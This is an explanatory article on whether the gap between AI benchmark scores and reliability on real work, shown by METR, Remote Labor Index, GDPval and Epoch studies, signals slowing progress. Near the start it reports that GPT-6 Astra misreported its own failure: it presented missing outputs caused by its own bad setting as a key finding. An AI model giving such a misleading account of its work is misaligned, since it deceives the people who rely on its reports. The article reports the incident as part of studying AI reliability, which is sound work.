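# Does the gap between AI benchmark scores and reliability on real work show that progress is slowing?

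## What is uneven about AI progress, and what would count as a slowdown?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are much better at some kinds of work than at others, and researchers disagree about what this means for the pace of progress. They track progress mostly by comparing systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. By late 2026, the leading systems score very high on many benchmarks but still often fail at ordinary work, especially when it is long or loosely specified. Some observers see this gap as a sign that progress on harder capabilities has stalled. Others expect those capabilities to arrive at much the same pace after a delay. Still others attribute the gap to the tests or to the workplaces that use the systems.

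OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra is a good example of the unevenness, because the research group Epoch AI has tested it on both unsolved mathematics and everyday work. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with no human help and a budget of $300 a problem. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the other four models settled none. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, from October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye gave GPT-6 Astra tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly. One was a small pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of those models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

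GPT-6 Astra's 3% score on the open problems is more impressive than its 65% average on the office tasks at Epoch. Mathematicians had tried and failed to solve the open problems, so 3% is a remarkable result. On the office tasks, the output satisfied about two-thirds of the items on a checklist for human employees, and Hong and colleagues would have rejected the output of every task or sent it back for revision. Real work means tasks that people do for an actual purpose, so the result has to be usable. Benchmark scores include partial credit, but if an office report misses a third of its requirements, its author or a colleague still has to fix it.

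Partial credit is only one source of the difference. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmark designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, without reference to a human standard. Designers also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models towards the test. Newer models have not closed the gap at Epoch. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tried on the group's tasks met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

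### Where the word "jagged" comes from

The usual word for this unevenness is "jagged", which comes from a working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), *Navigating the jagged technological frontier*, about an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4 (then the most capable model available), and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On a set of 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, according to the journal version. A separate group got a business problem that the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. In that group, 84% of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompting. The "frontier" was the boundary between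 tasks where AI helped and tasks where it hurt, and it was jagged because tasks that looked equally difficult to a consultant could fall on either side.

That experiment measured people using AI. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, applied the word "jagged" to the systems themselves. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, quotes him as saying that some things work extremely well, others fail catastrophically, and "it's not always obvious which is which". Karpathy contrasted this with people, whose abilities tend to rise together from birth to adulthood.

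*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines "jaggedness" more strictly, as strong spikes of ability in some domains combined with deficiencies in others, both judged against a human population of either average adults or experts. People have uneven skills too, so a model counts as jagged only to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the typical human one. The paper proposes profiles and an index to measure the difference. A model that fell equally far below the human average on every task would be perfectly smooth by this definition, as would one equally far above it.

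Jaggedness in this sense describes a system's abilities at one point in time, not how fast any of them are improving. Morris and colleagues expect it to last, though they acknowledge that it may be a temporary stage on the way to more general systems.

The boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly has certainly moved. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 experiment, no longer finds AI's weaknesses in simple errors or invented facts. In Mollick (2026), *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to rebuild a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the result, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week website with tests, and the model did not identify the problem until he complained. The boundary also does not neatly separate mathematics from everything else. In August, the mathematician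 Timothy Gowers argued in Gowers (2026), *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, that language models could not yet be better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, because their speed would then have produced a flood of results. He warned readers that his post would date quickly, and two months later OpenAI published a large batch of results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

### Four ways for a task to be harder

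People who say that AI is slowing down on "harder" tasks may mean tasks that are longer, are messier, have results that are more difficult to check, or leave less room for failure. Evidence about one of these properties is not necessarily evidence about the others.

The best-known measure is of task length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length here means human working time, not the model's running time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded about half the time at software tasks that would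 take an engineer around five hours. The doubling time, which is how long the time horizon of the best systems takes to double, was a little over six months between 2019 and 2025 on Cotra's figures.

A task can also be hard because it is messy, meaning that it has unclear goals, missing information, other people involved, or no clean way to score it. *CoworkerBench* (2026) simulates some of this. In one of its tasks, an AI agent plays a financial analyst who owes the chief financial officer a board presentation by 16:00. At 09:45 a colleague presses for an answer, and an agent that replies "Most likely yes" fails one of the task's nine checks, because it should have held back. The whole job fits into a day. It is difficult because the colleague wants an answer too early, and extra working time would not change that. The Epoch tests showed a similar division. In Mantell and Stewart's (2026)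 summary in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models did well on well-defined coding and data analysis but fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results.

A verifiable task is one whose result someone can check quickly, cheaply and accurately, usually with a program. Verifiability matters for training as well as testing, because much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Metz explains that this method suits mathematics and programming, where answers are right or wrong and code passes or fails its tests, much better than creative writing or philosophy. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds choosing a new research direction to the tasks it suits less well, since years may pass before anyone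 knows whether the choice was good. Even a short task with clear instructions, such as judging whether a philosophical argument is good, can be hard to verify.

The last property is the standard of success, which can change while the task stays the same. Accuracy is the average share of tasks that a system gets right, while reliability is how consistently and predictably it succeeds across repeated runs and changed conditions. Suppose two systems each process 90% of a company's invoices correctly. The first fails on all the handwritten invoices and none of the printed ones, while the second fails on a random tenth. The company can send the handwritten invoices to a clerk and trust the first system with the rest, but it has to check everything the second system does. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes real systems that often resemble the second one, answering one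 prompt correctly and then giving a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same.

These distinctions help explain the two results for GPT-6 Astra. An open conjecture may be extremely difficult, but it is stated exactly, Lean can check any proof, and one success in many attempts is enough because the failures cost only money. The pilot experiment at Epoch was far easier by a mathematician's standards, but it was open-ended, had no program to flag the bad setting, and gave the model only one attempt.

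### Level, rate and ceiling

"Slowdown" can mean that AI systems perform worse on one kind of work than on another (a difference in level), that they improve at that work more slowly (a difference in rate), or that they are approaching a ceiling they will not pass. Only the last two are slowdowns in the ordinary sense, but most of the evidence people cite in conversation, such as a recent mistake by a model, concerns level.

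A hypothetical chart plots an invented capability score by year. The upper line is mathematics, which starts at 50 and gains 10 points a year. The lower line is office work. In year 3, mathematics is at 80 and office work is at 50, a gap of 30 points. The table gives four different histories for the lower line, all of which reach 50 in year 3.

| Year | Mathematics | Office work, gaining 15 a year | Office work, gaining 10 a year | Office work, gaining 5 a year | Office work, at a ceiling |
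|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 70 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| 3 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The gap in year 3 alone does not show whether AI performance on office work is catching up, keeping pace, falling behind or stuck. Learning anything about the rate of progress requires results from the same test on at least two dates.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index are low but rising fast. Its main figure is the share of 240 real freelance projects for which human reviewers think a paying client would accept the AI system's work. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the best score was 2.5% in October 2025 and 16.1% the following July. Part of the rise came from a generous spending limit and a better set-up, in which one AI agent criticised another's work before delivery. Sometimes the rate of progress is known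 more precisely than the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas one plausible kind of error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

However, the measured rate of progress depends on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though each is a tenfold increase. If a family of systems kept doubling its time horizon at the same rate across both ranges, its progress would look steady on METR's chart but would speed up on a chart whose vertical axis showed difficulty.

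A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. A flat line near 100% may only mean that the test has run out of difficult tasks. Estimates also become less precise as a benchmark nears saturation, even before scores level off. For example, Cotra reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

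### Four accounts of the gap

The stall account is the view that harder capabilities are improving much more slowly than benchmark scores, or have stopped improving. One reason to believe it is that developers train AI most effectively on tasks whose results they can check, and the skills may not carry over to other work. The AI researcher François Chollet told Metz that AI has no general intelligence, only "a lot of different skills". He was not forecasting a stall, but his view would help explain one. If the stall account is right, the gap should keep widening as benchmark scores climb and performance on hard, messy work barely improves.

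On the lag account, harder capabilities improve at a similar rate from a lower start, so they arrive later. The economist Alex Imas, also quoted in Metz, says that the valleys in the technology "are closing", which would fit this account or one in which the harder capabilities improve faster. If the lag account is right, the delay should stay roughly constant, though it can look as if it is growing. Suppose systems have a time horizon of eight hours on coding and one hour on office work, and both double every six months. Office work is then three doublings, or 18 months, behind. A year later the horizons are 32 hours and four hours, so the difference has grown from seven hours to 28, but office work is still 18 months behind.

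On the measurement account, the apparent gap, or its change over time, comes largely from how people choose and score tests. If so, the gap should change when testers change the tasks or the scoring rule but keep the systems the same. In a small example from Epoch's own test, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. That was sensible, but it also took a success out of the average. The title of METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

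According to the bottleneck account, AI systems have improved, but other steps in the work limit the results. The Learning Agency's *The Gap Between AI's Advanced Capabilities And Everyday Use* (2026) attributes much of the gap to the tools, context, permissions and oversight around a system. Imas makes a related point about jobs, most of which combine tasks AI can do with tasks it cannot. If this is right, the gap between benchmark scores and finished work can persist or even widen while the systems get better at every separate step. The gap should then narrow when an organisation changes the step that was holding up the work, even without a new model, which the stall account gives no reason to expect.

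## How far does real work fall short of benchmark scores?

A model can do worse on real work than on a benchmark because the work is different, or because the people judging it apply a stricter standard than the benchmark's scoring rule. Researchers can separate the two causes by keeping the model's output the same and changing only the judge. This works well for software, since many coding benchmarks take their tasks from public projects whose human reviewers are still active.

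### The same code under two standards

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model changes the code, and a program runs tests on the change. In the projects themselves, a change has to do more than pass tests. A contributor submits it as a "pull request", and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, decides whether to merge it.

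METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares passing the benchmark's automatic tests with being accepted by a project's maintainers. METR paid four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests as they would any others. These covered 95 of the benchmark's problems and came from five models: GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, the newest from September 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers which submissions came from a model. It counted any change that failed the automatic tests as a rejection.

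Maintainers do not always agree with each other or with a project's past decisions. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic ones, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Without the adjustment, the difference is 34.9 points. The adjustment is rough because it relies on a sample of only 47 changes, and METR did not include that uncertainty in its error margins. Given sampling error alone, the true acceptance rate for human code could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The gap would be about 16 points at the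 lower rate and 30 at the higher one, so it exists across the whole range.

METR also converted the scores into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about eight minutes when graded by the maintainers. If horizons double every six months under both standards, the horizon under the maintainers' standard is about 16 months behind. This is only an illustration, because most problems in the benchmark take people a similar amount of time and METR had to extrapolate beyond them.

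The maintainers' reasons for rejecting code varied in seriousness. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem at all. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises, and clearer instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI gave the model such instructions when running it on a coding benchmark called FrontierCode. The message asked for "clean, mergeable code" that followed existing conventions and avoided unnecessary complexity.

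The review was unrealistic in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and some may have recognised the human changes, which were already part of their projects. But METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which they normally expect contributors to write. The biggest limitation now is that the newest model in the study is more than a year old.

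METR's evidence on the rate of improvement is much weaker than its evidence on the level of performance. The maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the automatic scores, by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. A 95% confidence interval would run from slightly below zero to about 20 points, so there may be no difference in the rate. The estimate also varies greatly with the choice of data.

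| Results included | How much more slowly maintainers' scores rose (points a year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that led the field at release, adjusted | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Problems from scikit-learn only, adjusted | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Problems from Sphinx only, adjusted | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| Problems from pytest only, adjusted | 23.7 | 10.5 |

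The minus sign for scikit-learn, a machine learning library, means that the maintainers' scores rose faster there than the automatic ones.

Even the main estimate shows the two scores improving at about the same pace in proportional terms, although the gap between them widens in percentage points. The adjusted and unadjusted figures differ only by the division by 68%, so we can calculate the averages behind them. The automatic scores averaged about 58% and rose by about 28 points a year, while the maintainers' adjusted scores averaged about 33% and rose by about 18 points a year. Both therefore gained roughly half of their average level each year.

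A merge rate also misses some kinds of progress. The share of changes that maintainers would merge was nearly the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. But many of Opus 4's failures were less serious, because its code passed tests that 3.7 Sonnet's code had failed and fell short only on quality.

### Other evidence that the standard matters

METR had tried a smaller version of the comparison seven months earlier. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original human authors' tests on 38% of them. METR staff then checked the code for missing or incorrect functions, inadequate tests, poor formatting and other faults. They judged that none of the submissions was ready to merge without substantial extra work.

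That result is harsher than the later one, but the tasks were much larger. The human solutions averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench sample. The reviewers were METR staff who knew that a model had written the code, and they counted missing tests against it. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Research Update* objected that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted. The 2026 study addressed several of these objections by using more models, outside reviewers and blind review, and it still found a gap, though a smaller one.

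Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. If this happened often, benchmark scores would understate what models can do. METR checked a non-random set of 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a change that maintainers would accept. Those problems came from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for unfair tests, so the error may be larger on other coding benchmarks.

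The standard for acceptable work also affects results outside coding. Fortune (2026) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which work by AI models was graded from 1 to 9. Models from late 2025 scored at least 7, defined as "minimally sufficient", or useful without any edits, on roughly 65% of tasks. Their chance of earning a 9, for "superior" work, never exceeded 50%, no matter how much time they had. Many competent employees would presumably miss a 9 as well, so Fortune goes too far in taking the lower figure as a sign that AI fails at complex jobs. But the study does show why a claim that AI can do some percentage of office work means little without the pass mark.

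### Paid freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built the Remote Labor Index with the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on Upwork and are what remained of an original 550 after filtering. They include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio editing, data analysis and web applications. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large ones raise the average to 28.9 hours and about $633. The benchmark leaves out work that involves talking to the client, physical labour, or results that take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking.

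For each project, three human reviewers compare the AI system's files with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files as at least equally good. The reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because almost every early project failed and reviewers who always voted "fail" would also have agreed.

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported a top score of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Scale Labs' leaderboards now show 21.25% for Claude Opus 5.5 (51 projects), 20.83% for GPT-6 Astra (50) and 17.92% for Claude Fable 5.1 (43). Fable 5.1 fails more than four-fifths of these projects, yet the same leaderboards give it 99.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of long software tasks. Unlike METR's comparison, this one changes the kind of work, the tools and the judges all at once,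 so it cannot show which of them matters most.

The early failures were often obvious. Scale's reviewers found amateurish quality in 45.6% of failed projects, incomplete work in 35.7%, and corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files in 17.6%, with some projects failing in several ways. Newer failures can be harder to spot. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a bathroom redesign for which GPT-5.5 had to deliver a 3D model and a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A reviewer could discover this only by opening the 3D file.

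The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human reviewers with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on four older systems until the judge's acceptance rate matched the human reviewers' rate of 3.3%, then applied it to two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by human reviewers | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older systems used for tuning | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

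The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly but greatly exaggerated their improvement. Between the older systems and Opus 4.8, the acceptance rate rose by about five points according to the human reviewers, but by nearly 16 according to the AI judge. An automatic grader can therefore misstate how fast models are improving as well as how good they are, most likely when new models make mistakes that the old ones did not.

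Project length does not explain the failures on the Remote Labor Index. In coding, tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI systems, and time horizons depend on that pattern. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in freelance work, where models did no worse on the longest projects than on the shortest. The models could not transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours. A single time horizon would be a poor measure of a system's usefulness to the clients for these projects.

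Outsiders cannot easily check the Remote Labor Index. Scale keeps 230 of the benchmark's 240 projects private, which helps keep them out of training data but also prevents independent review. Epoch AI, which grades benchmarks for quality, labels this one "Not enough info" instead of giving a verdict.

### Why GDPval gives a brighter picture

OpenAI's *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, also compares AI output with professional work, but models do far better on it. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other experts compare a person's output with a model's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

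In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval, but the same model scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval has since become less prominent in OpenAI's announcements, and the results tables for GPT-6 Astra do not list it. They do include other tests of professional work with much lower scores, such as 41.4% on AutomationBench and 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks.

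GDPval and the Remote Labor Index seem to have fairly similar pass marks, since both give credit for work as good as a professional's. The type of work probably explains more of the difference in scores. GDPval consists of knowledge work, such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations, which is close to what language models produce naturally. Many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require a system to operate specialist software and check by eye or ear whether the result is right.

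The judges also answer different questions. GDPval experts choose between two products, so a flawed one can win if the other is worse or less polished. Remote Labor Index reviewers decide whether a client would accept the delivery, so an otherwise good project can fail because of a missing file or a truncated video. According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, models that lost on GDPval usually did so because they formatted the result badly or did not follow the instructions exactly, and less often because they made factual errors. A colleague could quickly correct bad formatting or a missed instruction, while a distorted 3D model may need to be rebuilt from the beginning.

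Progress in operating software therefore matters for closing this gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that agents' success rate on OSWorld, a test of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, rose from 12% to about 66%. People complete about 72% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 72.6% on a version of OSWorld 2.0, up from 65.7% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These newer scores are not directly comparable with the human figure, because the tasks are new and the scoring, like that in Epoch's office test, includes partial credit.

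Even the Remote Labor Index may be easier than the average job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed it alongside GDPval and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on all three rise. But they argue that a high score would not mean AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. A freelancer's brief already contains the client's decisions, and in many jobs making those decisions is a large part of the work.

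Epoch's own tasks require more of that judgment, though the sample is small, with only six models and 11 tasks. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style and asked it to design a graphic. It produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer with the same assignment made a simple one. Nothing in the instructions would have specified exactly how much information to leave out.

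### Developers working with AI

All of these studies judge what a model produces on its own. In practice, people can correct its mistakes, and an imperfect draft may still save them time. METR tested this in early 2025 in a trial of 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one.

The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower. Afterwards, they still believed it had sped them up by about 20%. *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025) contrasts this result with the rapid gains on benchmarks at the time, when the leading models could already solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help. METR notes that the maintainer study makes the slowdown a little less surprising, because code that passes its tests may still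 need a lot of work before a project can use it.

The trial is weak evidence about developers in general, because its participants were experts on large, established projects. They had less to gain from help than a newcomer would, and more unwritten standards to enforce. The models could have slowed them down even while writing good code, since writing instructions, waiting for an answer and checking the result all take time. The bottleneck account predicts this kind of result.

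METR began a larger follow-up later in 2025. Developers from the first trial now appeared to be about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR distrusted these estimates mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that developers kept some work out of the experiment because they expected AI to speed it up.

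For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others, reducing the total from ten hours to seven and a half, a saving of 25%. But the developer does not want to risk having to do the first five by hand, so enters only the other five in the trial, which then finds that AI saves no time. As models improve, developers will hold back more tasks, so repeated trials could keep finding little benefit while the true benefit grows.

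Many developers had also started to run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task a poor measure of productivity. Suppose a developer used to finish one task in 90 minutes and now finishes three in two hours by running three agents side by side. Each task takes longer from start to finish, so a trial that timed individual tasks would record a slowdown, even though the developer's output per hour has more than doubled.

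The two developer trials are therefore hard to read as a trend. The shift from 19% slower with AI to somewhat faster is encouraging, and the withheld tasks suggest that the real improvement was larger, but the data don't show how much larger.

### Few measurements of change

There is strong evidence that AI models do worse on real work than their benchmark scores suggest. The maintainers in METR's study, the evaluators standing in for freelance clients and Epoch's staff all rejected much of the work they reviewed, although models did very well on automatic tests in the same period. The shortfall depends heavily on the type of work and the pass mark, so no single discount would convert a benchmark score into a success rate on real jobs.

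There is little evidence on whether the gap is changing. METR's maintainer study is the only one of these studies that applied both standards to the same tasks across several generations of models, and its estimate is consistent with either a widening or a constant gap. The Remote Labor Index has a longer record, but its test conditions have changed. At launch, each agent had a budget of $30 per project. By July 2026, most models had $50 and Claude Fable 5 had $150. They also had up to 24 hours, a graphics processor where needed, more than 30 professional programs, and a critic agent to help them. Running an older model under the new conditions would show how much of the rise in scores came from better models.

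The first published score for Fable 5 was 16.1%, but it covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test, according to 新智元. Scale's leaderboard later listed 15.8%. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%, still well above the next best model's 8.3%, so the interruption does not explain the jump.

A year of results on the same projects is still evidence against a complete stall in this kind of work, and it shows how misleading a short interval can be. In June 2026, HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* told human resources managers that the best score had "barely moved" since the launch. By then, the best result had risen from six successful projects to ten, a small change in percentage points but a two-thirds increase in the number of successes. In July, Fable 5 succeeded on 35 of the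 218 projects it attempted.

Epoch's tests are even less useful for measuring change over time. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI systems tasks from his own job, and they failed every one. The October test used a broader set of tasks and a detailed checklist, so we can't calculate a rate of improvement from the two results. The clearest sign of change is that Epoch now partly automates the basic chart-making that it dropped from the test.

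The main obstacle to better data is the cost of human judgment, so researchers least often repeat the measurements closest to real work. A program can score a new model on a coding benchmark within hours of the model's release. Scoring the Remote Labor Index requires trained reviewers who can open architectural drawings and animation files, and METR had to find maintainers and pay them by the hour. It is cheaper to collect companies' records of the work they delegate to AI, or to run the same task many times, but neither method includes an independent client's judgment of the finished work.

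## Why does a small error rate do so much damage on long tasks?

A system with excellent test scores can fail at a day's work because the client is strict, but also because long tasks give it more chances to go wrong. If an AI agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time.

The simplest model of this problem assumes that the chance of success, p, is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that one mistake ruins the task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n. To find the length at which the success rate falls to some level s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

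n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. The extra 0.9 percentage points remove nine-tenths of the mistakes, so the agent gets ten times as far. When mistakes are rare, the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step.

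*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. The table shows the step accuracy a system needs for each doubling of the task length it can manage.

| Steps completed at a 50% success rate | Accuracy needed per step | Gain over the previous row (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90.6% | |
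| 14 | 95.2% | 4.6 |
| 28 | 97.6% | 2.4 |
| 56 | 98.8% | 1.2 |
| 112 | 99.4% | 0.6 |
| 224 | 99.7% | 0.3 |

If a developer released one of these systems every six months, anyone who tested them on single steps would see smaller and smaller gains. On a benchmark of 500 steps, the last two systems would average about 3 and 1.5 mistakes, a difference that chance could easily hide. But the later system could handle tasks twice as long. The formula doesn't prove that real systems are improving this way. If step accuracy had stopped improving at 99.4%, short-task scores would look much the same, but the length of the tasks the systems could handle would have stopped growing.

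Sinha and colleagues also tested how far models could get on a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a list of five-letter words, each with a number. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, failed more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

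Models that reason before answering did much better. When adding up many numbers in a single turn, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each model's error rate was constant, GPT-5 was right on about 99.99% of steps and Gemini on about 99.81%. A test of single additions would have scored these two models almost equally, even though GPT-5 could handle about 18 times as many steps.

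### An agent's half-life

Most jobs do not divide into equal, countable steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord instead measured a task's length by how many minutes it would take a person. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each of those minutes, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying each minute, however long it has already lasted. Under this model, an agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life.

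In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The step formula also gives the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it. The 90% horizon is about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could therefore handle tasks of a little over three hours at 80% reliability, but less than nine minutes at 99%.

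Ord found that this model fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number for each agent and METR's has two. He compared the fits by eye and asked for a proper statistical test. The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be a third as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best agent in the data, the 80% horizon was about a quarter as long, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the estimates.

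### METR's curve and its slope

METR does not assume that an agent fails at a constant rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted what statisticians call a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of success to failure. At 50% success the ratio is 1 and the log-odds are 0. At 80% the ratio is 4 and the log-odds are ln(4), or 1.39. At 99% the ratio is 99 and the log-odds are 4.60. METR's curve is a straight line on this scale:

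log-odds of success = slope × log₂(50% horizon / task length)

The slope is how much an agent's log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. Two points on the curve are enough to calculate it. *tdko's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at 137 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes 2.45 doublings, over which the log-odds fall by 1.39. The slope is therefore 1.39 / 2.45, or about 0.56.

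This curve falls more gradually than Ord's. On a task four times as long as GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR's curve predicts success 24% of the time, while Ord's constant failure rate predicts about 6%. On a task a quarter as long as the horizon, METR's curve predicts 76% and Ord's predicts 84%. An agent on METR's curve does better on very long tasks but worse on short ones, where people would expect high reliability.

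### From a gap to a delay

If every horizon doubles at the same pace, the time by which one trails another is the number of doublings between them multiplied by the doubling time. The table shows this lag for GPT-5, using the recent estimate by Kinniment and colleagues of a 3.6-month doubling time.

| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon on METR's curve | Delay behind 50% | GPT-5's horizon at a constant failure rate | Delay behind 50% |
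|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 minutes | 9 months | 44 minutes | 6 months |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 14 months | 21 minutes | 10 months |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 29 months | 2 minutes | 22 months |

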